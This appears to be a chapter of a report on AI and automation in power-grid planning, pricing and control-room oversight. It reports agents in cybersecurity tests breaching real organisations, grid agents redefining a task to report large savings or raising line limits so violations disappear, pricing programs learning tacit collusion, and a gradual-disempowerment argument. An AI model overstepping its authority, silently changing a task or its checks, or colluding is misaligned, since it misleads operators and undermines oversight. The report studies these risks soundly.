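An engineer who tests an automated system has to make assumptions about how everything around it will behave. Suppose a grid can cope with losing 500 MW of demand at once, and ten 100 MW data centres each switch to their own generators whenever the grid's voltage dips. Each data centre passes when tested alone. But if one dip reaches all ten, the grid loses 1,000 MW of demand, even though each data centre behaves exactly as it did in its test.

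Ten systems can each pass their own test without anyone having tested how they behave together. To test them together, someone has to know whether they will react to the same event and to each other.

### Data centres that left the grid together

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a part that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States. The line's controls cut the power within a fraction of a second, then tried to switch the line back on, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault didn't clear, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which writes reliability standards for North America's grids, records six dips in 82 seconds.

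Data centres have batteries to carry them through a voltage dip. Many in the area also had a rule that counted dips. It typically moved the site to backup power after three within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. Of the roughly 1,500 MW of demand lost in total, about 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. To prevent this, an operator who knew about the counting rule would have had to notice the pattern and stop the line's controls within those 16 seconds.

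Both rules were reasonable. Retrying a line restores power quickly after a brief fault, and three dips in a minute are a good reason to doubt the grid's supply. If the line's controls had waited more than a minute before each later round of attempts, the count would not have reached three. But the grid's engineers would have needed to know the data centres' rule to choose that delay, and NERC learned about it by talking to data-centre owners after the event.

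The equipment that disconnected the data centres was protecting their computers and controlling their demand, and an engineer could have understood any of its rules in minutes. No AI system was allocating power, though some of the data centres may have been running AI models. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity argues that "no individual setting was wrong". The industry had copied designs from site to site, so thousands of devices reacted in the same way.

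The grid coped in 2024, but a larger event followed on 22 July 2026. After a line failed in Northern Virginia, data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. Losing so much demand pushed up the grid's voltage, which made data centres using another 1,099 MW disconnect. PJM, the regional grid operator, recorded a net fall in demand of about 3,800 MW, the largest such event in its history. Its operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes the standards allow but much too late to prevent the second round of disconnections.

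NERC had issued a Level 3 alert about this risk on 4 May 2026. It was only the third alert at that level in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). The draft text in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) explains that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for this kind of demand. It lists seven actions, including collecting data centres' protection settings, studying the grid's stability at least once a year, and setting up direct communication between control rooms and data centres.

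Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but they didn't have to take the actions. The alert also wasn't addressed to the data centres, which are not registered with NERC. In July the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to write binding standards, though PJM doesn't expect requirements that data centres stay connected through a dip until 2027.

### RAND's simulated grid

More capable decision-makers might cause a different problem. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, studied this by adapting an existing model of a grid. Some players are generators, which choose how much power to produce. The others are load aggregators, which combine the demand of many customers and choose how much to consume. Their payoffs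 are

generator's payoff = −cost of generation − λ × |supply − demand|

aggregator's payoff = benefit of consumption − λ × |supply − demand|

where λ is large enough that every player cares about keeping the grid balanced. The researchers scored the whole grid by adding up the benefits, then subtracting the costs and one penalty for any imbalance.

At each step, the model picks one player at random to change its output or demand, unless a simulated communications fault has cut that player off. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to *e*<sup>*T* × payoff</sup>, so it usually chooses a good action but sometimes a bad one. If *T* is 1 and a player has two actions with payoffs of 3 and 0, it picks the better one about 95 per cent of the time.

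An AI-enabled player weighs every action open to it, while the others consider only actions close to their current ones. The researchers used this restriction to represent human caution and limited time. They tried one, three, six, ten and twelve AI-enabled players on each side, and six on one side only. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

The grid's score rose slowly and steadily towards the best outcome when few players were AI-enabled, and faster when more were. But with about six or more AI-enabled players on each side, some runs dropped to a much poorer equilibrium, and this happened in more runs as adoption grew. When the researchers reran the original model, in which every player could weigh every action, no run that settled in the poor equilibrium returned to the best outcome.

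The paper's explanation is that a player choosing from a long list of options can make a very large mistake. Suppose supply and demand are equal, and an ordinary generator can change its output by at most 5 MW in a turn. If it chooses wrongly, the next player can correct the mistake. If an AI-enabled generator wrongly cuts 50 MW, ordinary generators need ten correct turns to replace the power, and another AI-enabled player may make a new mistake before they finish.

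The researchers then limited the AI-enabled players to nearby actions as well, but let them keep their other advantages. The drift disappeared, and the final score was about −970,000. This is much better than the poor equilibrium, at about −4.5 million, but worse than the roughly −15,000 that the grid reached with one unrestricted AI-enabled player on each side. On these figures, the limit would improve the average score only if more than about 21 per cent of unrestricted runs ended in the poor equilibrium. Someone who cared most about avoiding the worst result might accept the limit even if far fewer runs ended there. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a looser limit might lower the score less.

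The simulation is weak evidence about real grids. The researchers modelled three other advantages of AI (faster decisions, fewer communication failures and a greater tendency to pick the best action), and none caused the drift. They also couldn't fully replicate the original model, which had not shown the better outcome near zero. Their model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading blackouts, and it represents AI only as a player with a longer list of options. RAND published the paper to invite comments, without formal peer review. The simulation shows how wider choice could harm a grid, but not how likely that is.

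### How programs can learn not to compete

Automated bidding is already common among battery operators. Programs that bid against each other for long enough might learn to keep prices high, even if their owners never agreed to do so.

Suppose two power plants sell into the same market every five minutes, and each can ask a high or a low price. One plant's profit depends on both choices:

| Profit per round | Rival asks a high price | Rival asks a low price |
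|---|---|---|
| Ask a high price | $10 | $2 |
| Ask a low price | $15 | $6 |

In a single round, the low price always earns more, so both plants should choose it and make $6 each. But suppose the rival responds to a price cut by charging the low price for the next two rounds before returning to the high one. Undercutting then earns $15 + $6 + $6 = $27 over three rounds, while staying high earns $30.

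A program can discover this by trial and error. In a common method called Q-learning, it keeps an estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation, and updates it after every round:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gives later profit. Undercutting gains $5 now and loses $4 in each of the next two rounds. If δ is 0.5, the two losses together count as only $3, so undercutting pays. If δ is 0.95, they count as $7.41, so the program learns to leave the price high.

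Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that pricing programs can learn to collude without being instructed to. They let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market, usually with two sellers. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopoly would charge. When one program cut its price, the other retaliated with price cuts for a while before prices gradually recovered. The effect weakened as the number of sellers rose, but was still substantial with three or four.

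The punishment matters because high prices alone don't prove collusion. In earlier simulations by other researchers, programs with no memory and no concern for the future, which therefore couldn't punish anyone, also kept prices high. Calvano and colleagues suspected that those programs had failed to learn the best strategy. A firm would probably replace software that performed so badly.

Training time is a serious objection to applying these results to real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, though they began raising prices much earlier. In an electricity market that runs every five minutes, 100,000 rounds would take 347 days, and demand, fuel prices and rivals would all change in that time. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulated rivals may behave differently from real ones.

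### Evidence from German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which let researchers look for the effect in a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations using it, so they inferred each station's adoption from a sudden change in how it set prices. Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

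In a 2020 working-paper version, Assad and co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9 per cent, but only where a station had local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted it and didn't change if only one did. A 28 per cent rise would take a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10 cents, so drivers would pay roughly 2 cents a litre more.

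You would expect this pattern if the programs had learned to stop undercutting each other. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, a station with no competitors should have gained too, and so should one that adopted it alone. But the researchers inferred the adoption dates and could not observe the programs learning, so the study is better evidence of weaker competition than of a particular strategy. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, wrote that adoption "may have softened competition".

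### Simulated electricity markets

Electricity markets have few sellers, and they compete repeatedly, which makes collusion easier. Full power lines can also raise prices by leaving buyers with no alternative to a nearby plant. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tried to separate these two causes of high prices. They simulated 18 versions of a market with four generators, each controlled by a learning program, and ran each version for 100,000 rounds. They then examined the three versions that looked most informative.

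The researchers forced one generator to compete aggressively in each of the three versions. In two of them, its rivals responded by lowering their own bids, which cut that generator's profit, and later raised their bids again. In the third, no rival retaliated, so market power was a better explanation for the high prices.

The researchers also retrained the programs with almost no memory or concern for future profit. The retaliation disappeared in the two suspicious versions, but bids did not consistently fall, so some of the high prices there must also have come from market power. A regulator looking only at prices could not have told the three versions apart.

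The researchers did not run these tests on the other 15, so two out of 18 is not an estimate of how often collusion would occur. Demand and costs never changed, and the small grid came from earlier work, where it was designed to make strong collusion possible. The programs bid independently, but the training method could use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not normally share. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou describe their results as an alarm bell and not as conclusive.

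### When competitors use the same software

Competitors may not need to learn about each other if the same company's software writes their bids. In Australia's main electricity market, two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, operate two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) tested whether batteries with the same supplier are operated as if their owners had a stake in each other's profits.

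Similar bids aren't enough to show this, because batteries with the same forecasts would bid alike even if each served only its owner. Eschenbaum therefore changed one battery's bid at a time, recalculated the market and looked for cases where the battery had turned down a profit. If it was acting as if it valued the other owners' profits, changes of this kind should satisfy

owner's gain + λ × effect on other owners with the same software ≤ 0

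Here λ is the weight given to other owners' profits, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same as the battery owner's own). Suppose offering 10 MW at a lower price would earn a battery's owner an extra $100, but would also lower the market price and cost other customers of the same supplier $150. Software that served only the owner would lower the offer, but software with a λ of 1 wouldn't, because the owners would lose $50 overall.

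The estimated λ was close to 1 during the evening peak where one supplier's software controlled about 30 to 70 per cent of the battery capacity priced near the market price. There was no sign of the effect below 30 per cent, and above 70 per cent too few separate owners remained for a reliable test. Eschenbaum estimated that the effect cost consumers about $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids stayed the same.

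The result depends on estimating what a battery could earn by keeping its energy for later. If the estimate is too low, a battery that sensibly holds back energy will look as if it is refusing to compete. However, Eschenbaum repeated the test with 500 comparable groups of batteries that used different suppliers, and none explained the behaviour as well as the real groups did. This is the most direct evidence so far from an electricity market, but it comes from a single preprint. It also doesn't show whether the software was designed to behave this way, learned to, or does so as a side effect.

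A battery owner who reviewed these bids would probably see nothing wrong, since batteries are supposed to hold back energy for a better price. A competition authority that looked only at who owned the batteries could also miss the problem, because 83 per cent of the profit that the batteries protected by holding back went to firms it would count as independent competitors.

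## What changes when general-purpose AI agents draw up the plans?

An optimiser solves a problem that someone has already written down, while an AI agent may write the problem itself. The agent can take a request in plain English, choose the data, build the model, run the optimiser and explain the result.

Suppose an agent sets up the two-plant example but leaves out plant A's limit of 100 MW. The optimiser takes all 150 MW from A and reports an optimal cost of $3,000, when the true minimum is $4,500. The optimiser worked correctly, because $3,000 is the lowest cost for the problem it received.

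Agents also work in a loop, in which they look at the situation, decide what to do, act, record the result and start again. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn that errors can build up as the loop repeats. If a study takes 20 steps and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 82 per cent.

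### One grid study, step by step

*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) describes AgentiGrid, an agent that connects a language model to grid-simulation software from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The user supplies the grid data and types a goal. The language model proposes a change, such as raising one plant's output. A conventional program checks that the command is valid, applies it to a copy of the data, runs the simulation and returns a short summary. This repeats until the model decides it has finished or reaches a limit, which was 20 rounds in the tests. The language model then picks the best result for the report.

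The researchers gave four language models the same three tasks on an artificial 200-node grid representing part of Illinois. The first was a trick question. The models had to lower the generation cost by changing the plants' output, but the starting dispatch, at $27,564, was already economic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found no improvement. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported savings of 36.9 and 34.9 per cent, but they had changed the task to unit commitment, which includes switching plants off.

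A manager who saw only the 36.9 per cent saving might think the agent had found a much better dispatch. The saving could be worth having, but it raises questions that the original task didn't. For example, a plant that is off may need hours to restart, so the grid may be less able to cope with a breakdown.

The second task was to find the power lines whose failure would do the most harm. All four models identified the same line as critical, and three also found another whose loss left the grid with no workable solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed this second line and reported that no such case existed. GLM-5.1 found it, though both models stopped after seven rounds. On the third task, about variable wind power, all four models agreed on the main result.

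Similar choices arise at every step of a study:

| Step | What an agent may choose | How the answer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Which question to answer | Switching plants off looks like a better dispatch |
| Choose the data | Demand forecast, list of available plants | A cheap plant is missing from the list |
| Write the model | Objective, constraints, units | A missing limit makes $4,500 look like $3,000 |
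| Run the simulations | Which cases to try, when to stop | The report misses a dangerous line failure |
| Explain the result | Which result counts as best | The cheapest case doesn't answer the question |

AgentiGrid's developers anticipated the problem in the last row. If a user asks how much demand a grid can carry, choosing the cheapest result would select the case where the agent changed nothing, because costs rise with demand. AgentiGrid therefore uses the language model to identify the user's type of goal before picking a result. If that fails, it picks the one with the lowest cost.

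AgentiGrid's language model can also change the limits. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 110 MW, and the agent raises the limit to 120 MW. The program then checks the line against the new limit and reports no violation. That result is correct in a study of an upgraded line, but wrong in a study of today's grid. AgentiGrid records every command, so a reviewer can find the change, but only by reading the record as well as the report.

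### What a solver can't correct

Language models do these calculations poorly on their own. In *PS-HalluBench* (2026), ten models answered only 39.35 per cent of 200 questions about power systems correctly. Connecting a model to a solver helps a great deal with the arithmetic. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) found that an agent with a solver reported the solver's numbers accurately, while a language model working alone gave power flows that broke basic physical laws.

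Errors in the optimisation model are harder to catch, because the program can still run normally. *OptArgus* (2026) lists many types, such as maximising a quantity the user wanted to minimise, treating a strict limit as a preference, and using the wrong units. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 561 optimisation tasks. Of the 4,602 programs that reported an optimal solution, 338 (7.3 per cent) gave the wrong value.

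The failure rate depends heavily on the task. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites a test on problems built from several parts, in which 91.1 per cent of one model's programs produced a feasible solution but only 0.5 per cent described the right problem. The survey also describes how to look for missing constraints by changing a limit and seeing whether the cost changes. If someone lowers plant A's limit to 90 MW, the correct cost rises to $4,800, but the faulty model still gives $3,000, so the limit must be missing. Lowering plant B's limit by the same amount changes nothing even in a correct model, because B is half idle, so an unchanged cost is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove there is an error.

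The same data can also support more than one conclusion. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents testing the same hypothesis on the same data reached sharply different conclusions because they chose different statistical methods. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents told to hold opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions. Neither study was about resource allocation, but an agent estimating future electricity demand has to make similar choices of method. A company that wants a new power line could get a favourable forecast without changing the data.

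Human analysts also disagree. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 73 human teams tested one hypothesis about social policy and couldn't agree on whether the effect was positive or negative. Agents at least make it easy to repeat an analysis 100 times and publish the whole range of answers. A regulator who receives only one answer can't tell whether it is typical.

### Prototypes for the control room

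Most agents that researchers have built for electricity grids are prototypes. Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind is one of the best known. An operator can ask it to find the cheapest dispatch, then to raise demand at some point on the grid, then to name the most dangerous line failures. A planning agent passes each request to a specialist agent, which runs conventional software.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) presents an early prototype and tests it with six language models on standard test grids. All six solved the dispatch problem on a 118-node grid every time. When asked for the five most critical lines, five models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137 per cent. GPT-5 Mini gave a slightly different list and a worst overload of 165 per cent. The researchers had no reference answer, so they couldn't tell whether GPT-5 Mini had made a mistake or the other five had missed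 something. A grid of this size has fewer than 200 lines and transformers, so a conventional program could test the failure of each one in turn and settle the question.

One of the paper's own sample sessions shows that numbers can all come from trusted tools and still not make sense together. GridMind reported demand of 4,242 MW but generation of only 3,868 MW, a gap of about 374 MW that can't exist on a working grid. The agent rightly pointed out the gap, suggested that it was probably a reporting mismatch, and recommended checking it. But the software had already rated the solution 7.2 out of 10 and its convergence as good.

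Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, an article for the public, says the system consistently produced correct results and is meant to support operators, not replace them. The first claim fits the dispatch tests better than the search for critical lines. (A separate project with almost the same name, described in *Grid-Mind* (2026), studies new grid connections and passed 49 of its 56 test scenarios.)

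In eGridGPT, a design from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies), a language model would suggest actions, a simulation of the grid would test them, and the operator would choose among those that looked safe. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a much smaller task, matching equipment names across two sets of grid records. The model took about a minute to do what usually takes staff weeks. This is useful, but it is little evidence of how good the model's advice would be in an emergency. By June 2026 the project had a dashboard for control-room alarms, which *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents along with a list of obstacles to adoption.

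The French grid operator RTE is working on agents for planning studies. One agent would propose a plan, a person would approve it, and other agents would carry out the steps, with further approvals along the way. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, report that in early tests an agent completed a study of line failures, including on grids as large as RTE's. They haven't yet measured its accuracy, and say that several problems must be solved before anyone can use such agents in operations. RTE's software can export each study as an ordinary program, so an engineer could repeat the study without the agent.

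### The Genesis Mission's grid projects

The US government is paying for more of this work through the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the country's scientific productivity with AI. On 22 July 2026, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) named 278 projects across many fields. The department still had to negotiate with the selected projects and could withdraw.

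The grid projects include an Arizona State University planning tool that would assess thousands of scenarios and pick out the most critical, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) also describes a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" from the research institute EPRI.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's GridSearch system looks for places to connect data centres, using a learned model of the grid rather than a general-purpose agent. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* reports the lead scientist's claim that it does in minutes what used to take months. In a later round of Genesis awards, Brookhaven was awarded a $14.2 million project to build a model that can run a billion simulations a day, with several electricity companies as partners, according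 to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*.

A billion simulations a day is more than 11,000 a second, too many for planners to judge one by one. Planners could consider far more possible futures than they do now, but they would see only the few that the software selected, so they would have to judge the rule it used to select them.

### Plans that take years to test

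A shop manager learns within a day whether a salad order was too large. Someone who approves power lines may wait ten years to see whether one was needed, and by then the planning software will have changed many times. They may see only a few results in a career.

Suppose peak demand on a grid is 1,000 MW. One agent assumes it will grow by 1 per cent a year, and another assumes 3 per cent. Their forecasts for 15 years later are 1,161 MW and 1,558 MW, a difference that could decide whether the grid needs a new line. But after one year the forecasts differ by only 20 MW, and a cold winter could easily hide that difference.

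A fishing quota can go wrong just as slowly. Suppose a stock of 100,000 tonnes grows by 10 per cent a year, but an agent estimates 12 per cent and recommends a permanent catch of 12,000 tonnes a year. The stock then changes according to

next year's stock = 1.1 × this year's stock − 12,000

After one year the fish stock has fallen by 2 per cent, and after five years by 12 per cent. If surveys can be off by 15 per cent either way, officials may still not be sure there is a problem. After ten years the stock is down by 32 per cent, and in the 19th year it runs out. Real fish stocks don't grow at a constant rate, and officials normally revise quotas, but a small error can still do a lot of damage before the evidence is clear.

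For a mine, the full results take decades, and even then nobody sees what would have happened under the plan that the company rejected.

Testing an agent on past decisions gives only partial evidence of how well it plans. A company could give it the data from 2010, ask for a plan and compare the plan with what happened. But a language model's training text may include more recent material that shows which forecasts turned out to be wrong, so the test could overstate its ability. Success on short-term tasks isn't a reliable guide either, because an agent that is good at dispatch may still be bad at predicting where people will live in 2045. The agent's written explanation may also justify the plan without showing how the agent chose it.

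### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

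Both incidents show that telling an agent what it may do isn't enough to keep it within those limits. An agent that only drafts a grid study doesn't need access to a power plant's controls. The agents in these incidents were taking hacking tests, not allocating resources, so the incidents can't show how often an agent planning a power line would exceed its instructions.

### Would institutions still serve people?

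*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. That dependence gives people influence beyond their votes and consumer choices. If AI does most of the work, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

Each step towards automation may look sensible, because automating saves money and organisations that refuse may fall behind. The losses of human influence can also reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politics and weaken the laws that protect people. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

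Suppose 100 MW of electricity is auctioned for one hour. A town's supplier bids €200 per MWh for 60 MW, and a highly automated company bids €300 per MWh for all 100 MW. An auction that maximises economic surplus gives everything to the company. Voters could demand a rule that reserves 60 MW for the town, which would reduce measured surplus by €6,000. But a government that gets most of its revenue from such companies, and little from the town, may be less willing to pass the rule.

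Physical limits are one reason to doubt that this would happen quickly. However fast an agent draws up a plan, somebody still has to find the land, make the transformers and build the line, so people have years to object. That time helps only if they keep the skills to examine the plan and the power to stop it.

Companies also have legal reasons to keep people in charge. Choi and colleagues leave the final decision to a human operator partly because eGridGPT isn't legally accountable. A company that could face a lawsuit over a blackout will want someone who can answer for the decision. But a person can sign a plan without being able to evaluate it, and liability then does more to preserve their job than to preserve human judgement.

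Competition could also protect people, because a shop can leave a supplier whose software serves it badly. This reply is weaker for electricity networks, since a household can't choose a different power line. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that competition pushes companies to automate, which partly weakens the reply.

The best evidence against rapid change is that grid operators are reluctant to give up control. Choi points out that the grid follows physical laws rather than probabilities, that AI may fail in extreme cases it has never seen, and that utilities want proof of reliability before they innovate. But reluctance can fade once a tool saves enough work. For example, Great Britain's control room resumed using its optimiser for batteries within weeks of the pricing fault.

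These replies don't rule out gradual disempowerment, but they make a sudden version of it unlikely in energy, mining or food. Kulveit and colleagues may also overestimate how well people are protected when institutions depend on them. Telangana's government needed the votes of poor families but still wrongly cancelled ration cards.

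## Can a human supervisor catch a bad decision in time?

To stop a bad decision, a supervisor has to notice it, work out what is wrong and act before it does harm. An organisation can have supervisors approve each action in advance, watch the software and interrupt it, set only its goals and limits, or review its decisions afterwards. These arrangements need very different amounts of attention.

### How much attention each arrangement needs

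A program that decides every five minutes whether a battery should charge or discharge makes 288 decisions a day, or 28,800 for 100 batteries. If one decision in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the program makes about 29 seriously wrong decisions a day across the 100 batteries.

| Arrangement | Assumed work | Attention needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | 30 seconds for every decision | Ten people at every moment |
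| Supervision with power to interrupt | Five minutes for each alarm, with alarms on 1% of decisions | One person at every moment |
| Control of goals and limits only | 15 minutes every three months for each of 2,000 settings | About one full-time job |
| Review afterwards | Ten minutes for each of 100 randomly chosen decisions a day | About 17 hours of work a day |

With one approver instead of ten, each decision would get three seconds. A more thorough check that took ten minutes wouldn't work however many staff there were, because the program would replace each decision before anyone had finished checking it.

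Supervision needs fewer people because supervisors check only the decisions that raise an alarm. If the alarms catch 90 per cent of the bad decisions, only 26 of the day's 288 alarms are for bad decisions, and three bad decisions raise no alarm. The workload can also rise far above the average. If a storm sets off alarms at all 100 batteries, one supervisor has more than eight hours of work to do in five minutes.

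People who set only the program's goals and limits don't get busier when it makes more decisions. But a wrong setting affects every decision that depends on it, and a program controlling one battery makes about 26,000 decisions in three months.

Reviewing a decision afterwards is too late to stop it, and a small sample usually misses rare mistakes. In this example, the 100 decisions checked each day have only a 10 per cent chance of including a bad one, so reviewers would need about a month to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. They are more likely to find faults that repeat.

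Real control rooms have few people to spare. In *Human-Centred Information Visualisation for Improved Situational Awareness*, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) studied the operator of Australia's main electricity market. It has two control rooms, each with two operators on shift. Each operator has seven screens, and the training scenarios used 28 different applications. If these four people divided 28,800 approvals a day between them and did nothing else, they would have 12 seconds for each decision. Researchers at the French grid operator RTE had already concluded in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) that supervision "cannot reasonably scale up anymore".

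One answer is to require human approval only for the decisions that need it most. Sharma and Pursiainen would require it when operators restore service after a failure, because a mistake then can do major harm. They would use supervision for steady operation and maintenance. They want people to set the goals and limits in a crisis, though they also point out that stress and information overload make human judgement worse then.

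In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them one by one, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases.

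### Why people accept wrong advice

When a system is nearly always right, checking it seems pointless. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong and each check takes ten minutes, a supervisor does about 167 hours of checking for every mistake they find. Most people will start to check less carefully long before that. Psychologists call the result *automation bias*, where people may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the system didn't warn them.

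*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how hard it is to correct this with a better display. The AI advice was wrong in a quarter of the trials. Some participants saw only the advice, while others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input.

| | Advice only | Advice with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
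| Right choice overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The additions improved the overall result, but only because people followed the AI more often, and they caught fewer of its mistakes. Anyone who had accepted all the advice without looking at it would have been right 75 per cent of the time, so human judgement made the result worse in both groups.

If the supervisors of the 100 batteries behaved like the second group, they would stop about ten of the day's 29 bad decisions and overturn about 6,500 good ones. People would probably override such a reliable system less often, but then they would catch fewer of its mistakes.

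Participants in the experiment followed most of the AI's mistakes, but a simple test for over-reliance would have missed this. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) mentions one such test, which checks whether people accept advice more often than it is right. Participants accepted 69.5 per cent of the advice, and 75 per cent of it was right, so on average they trusted the AI too little.

Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but only to a limited extent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on questions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and participants saw only its answer, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the others 75.5 per cent. A control group that saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

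Pilots can make the same error. In one scenario in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport to divert to, and the AI favoured Hanover, which was running out of capacity. One of the eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with six, four and three out of eight with three versions of the AI system. In groups this small, only the difference between one and six is hard to explain by chance. Some pilots said the system's red highlights were hard to ignore, even when they judged that the highlighted problem wasn't critical.

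### Losing the skill to take over

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation can leave operators unprepared to take over. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch a system that rarely fails, which people can't do well for long, and take over when something unusual happens. But skills fade without use, so the operator gets the hardest cases without the regular practice needed to handle them.

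Suppose a grid needs manual control once every two years, and five teams share the shifts. Each team will face such an event about once in ten years, and a new operator may never have seen one.

Operators also lose track of the current situation, which engineers call being *out of the loop*. Someone who takes over a plant after an alarm may have to discover that a valve has been sticking and a tank is unusually full before they can choose a safe action, whereas someone who had controlled the plant all morning would already know.

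New staff may also find it harder to learn from experienced ones. Picault and Goubet report that expert grid operators face growing workload pressure and have little time to mentor newcomers. They suggest that an AI assistant could explain the software and propose alternative approaches. That may help trainees, but those who learn the work mainly from the assistant will be less able to tell when it is wrong.

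### The blackout that nobody saw coming

Just after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working without showing an error. The operators' screens displayed no new alarms, so the grid appeared to be in good order.

The first of three major power lines failed at 15:05 after touching a tree, and the other two had failed by 15:41. Staff at other companies and at FirstEnergy's own power plants phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators saw nothing on their screens to confirm it. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed but didn't tell the control room that the alarms were affected. Just after 16:05 another line failed, and the blackout spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario within minutes. About 50 million people lost power.

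The operators had almost two hours between the software failure and the final collapse. Their main problem was that they treated the lack of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong. A test alarm every minute would have helped, because they would have noticed within a minute or two when it failed to appear.

The regional coordinator, which was supposed to watch the wider grid, also had a program that could have warned of the danger. But someone had switched off its automatic updates that day to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

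### What experiments with operators have found

Few experiments have tested whether grid operators catch bad advice from AI. One of the first AI tools in a grid control room is GridOptions, which the Dutch grid company TenneT uses to prevent overloaded lines. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and shows operators the evidence for and against several possible actions, instead of giving them one recommendation to accept or reject.

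*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. On scales from 0 to 100, the operators scored 90 for completing the test's tasks but only 69.2 for trust in AI. Moderate trust could be useful, since it gives operators a reason to check the tool's suggestions. The test showed that the operators can use GridOptions, but it included no poor suggestions, so it did not show whether they would notice the tool's mistakes.

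TenneT and RTE belong to AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that by September 2025 the project had defined 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for testing such systems, along with ways to measure operators' trust and workload. This is a good plan for an experiment, but the report gives no results from operators.

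The closest industrial study, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), tested 92 people in four equal groups on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper instructions. The second had alarms ranked by importance, the third also had its instructions on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI assistant. Everyone faced three emergencies. In the hardest, they had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating while alarms flooded in.

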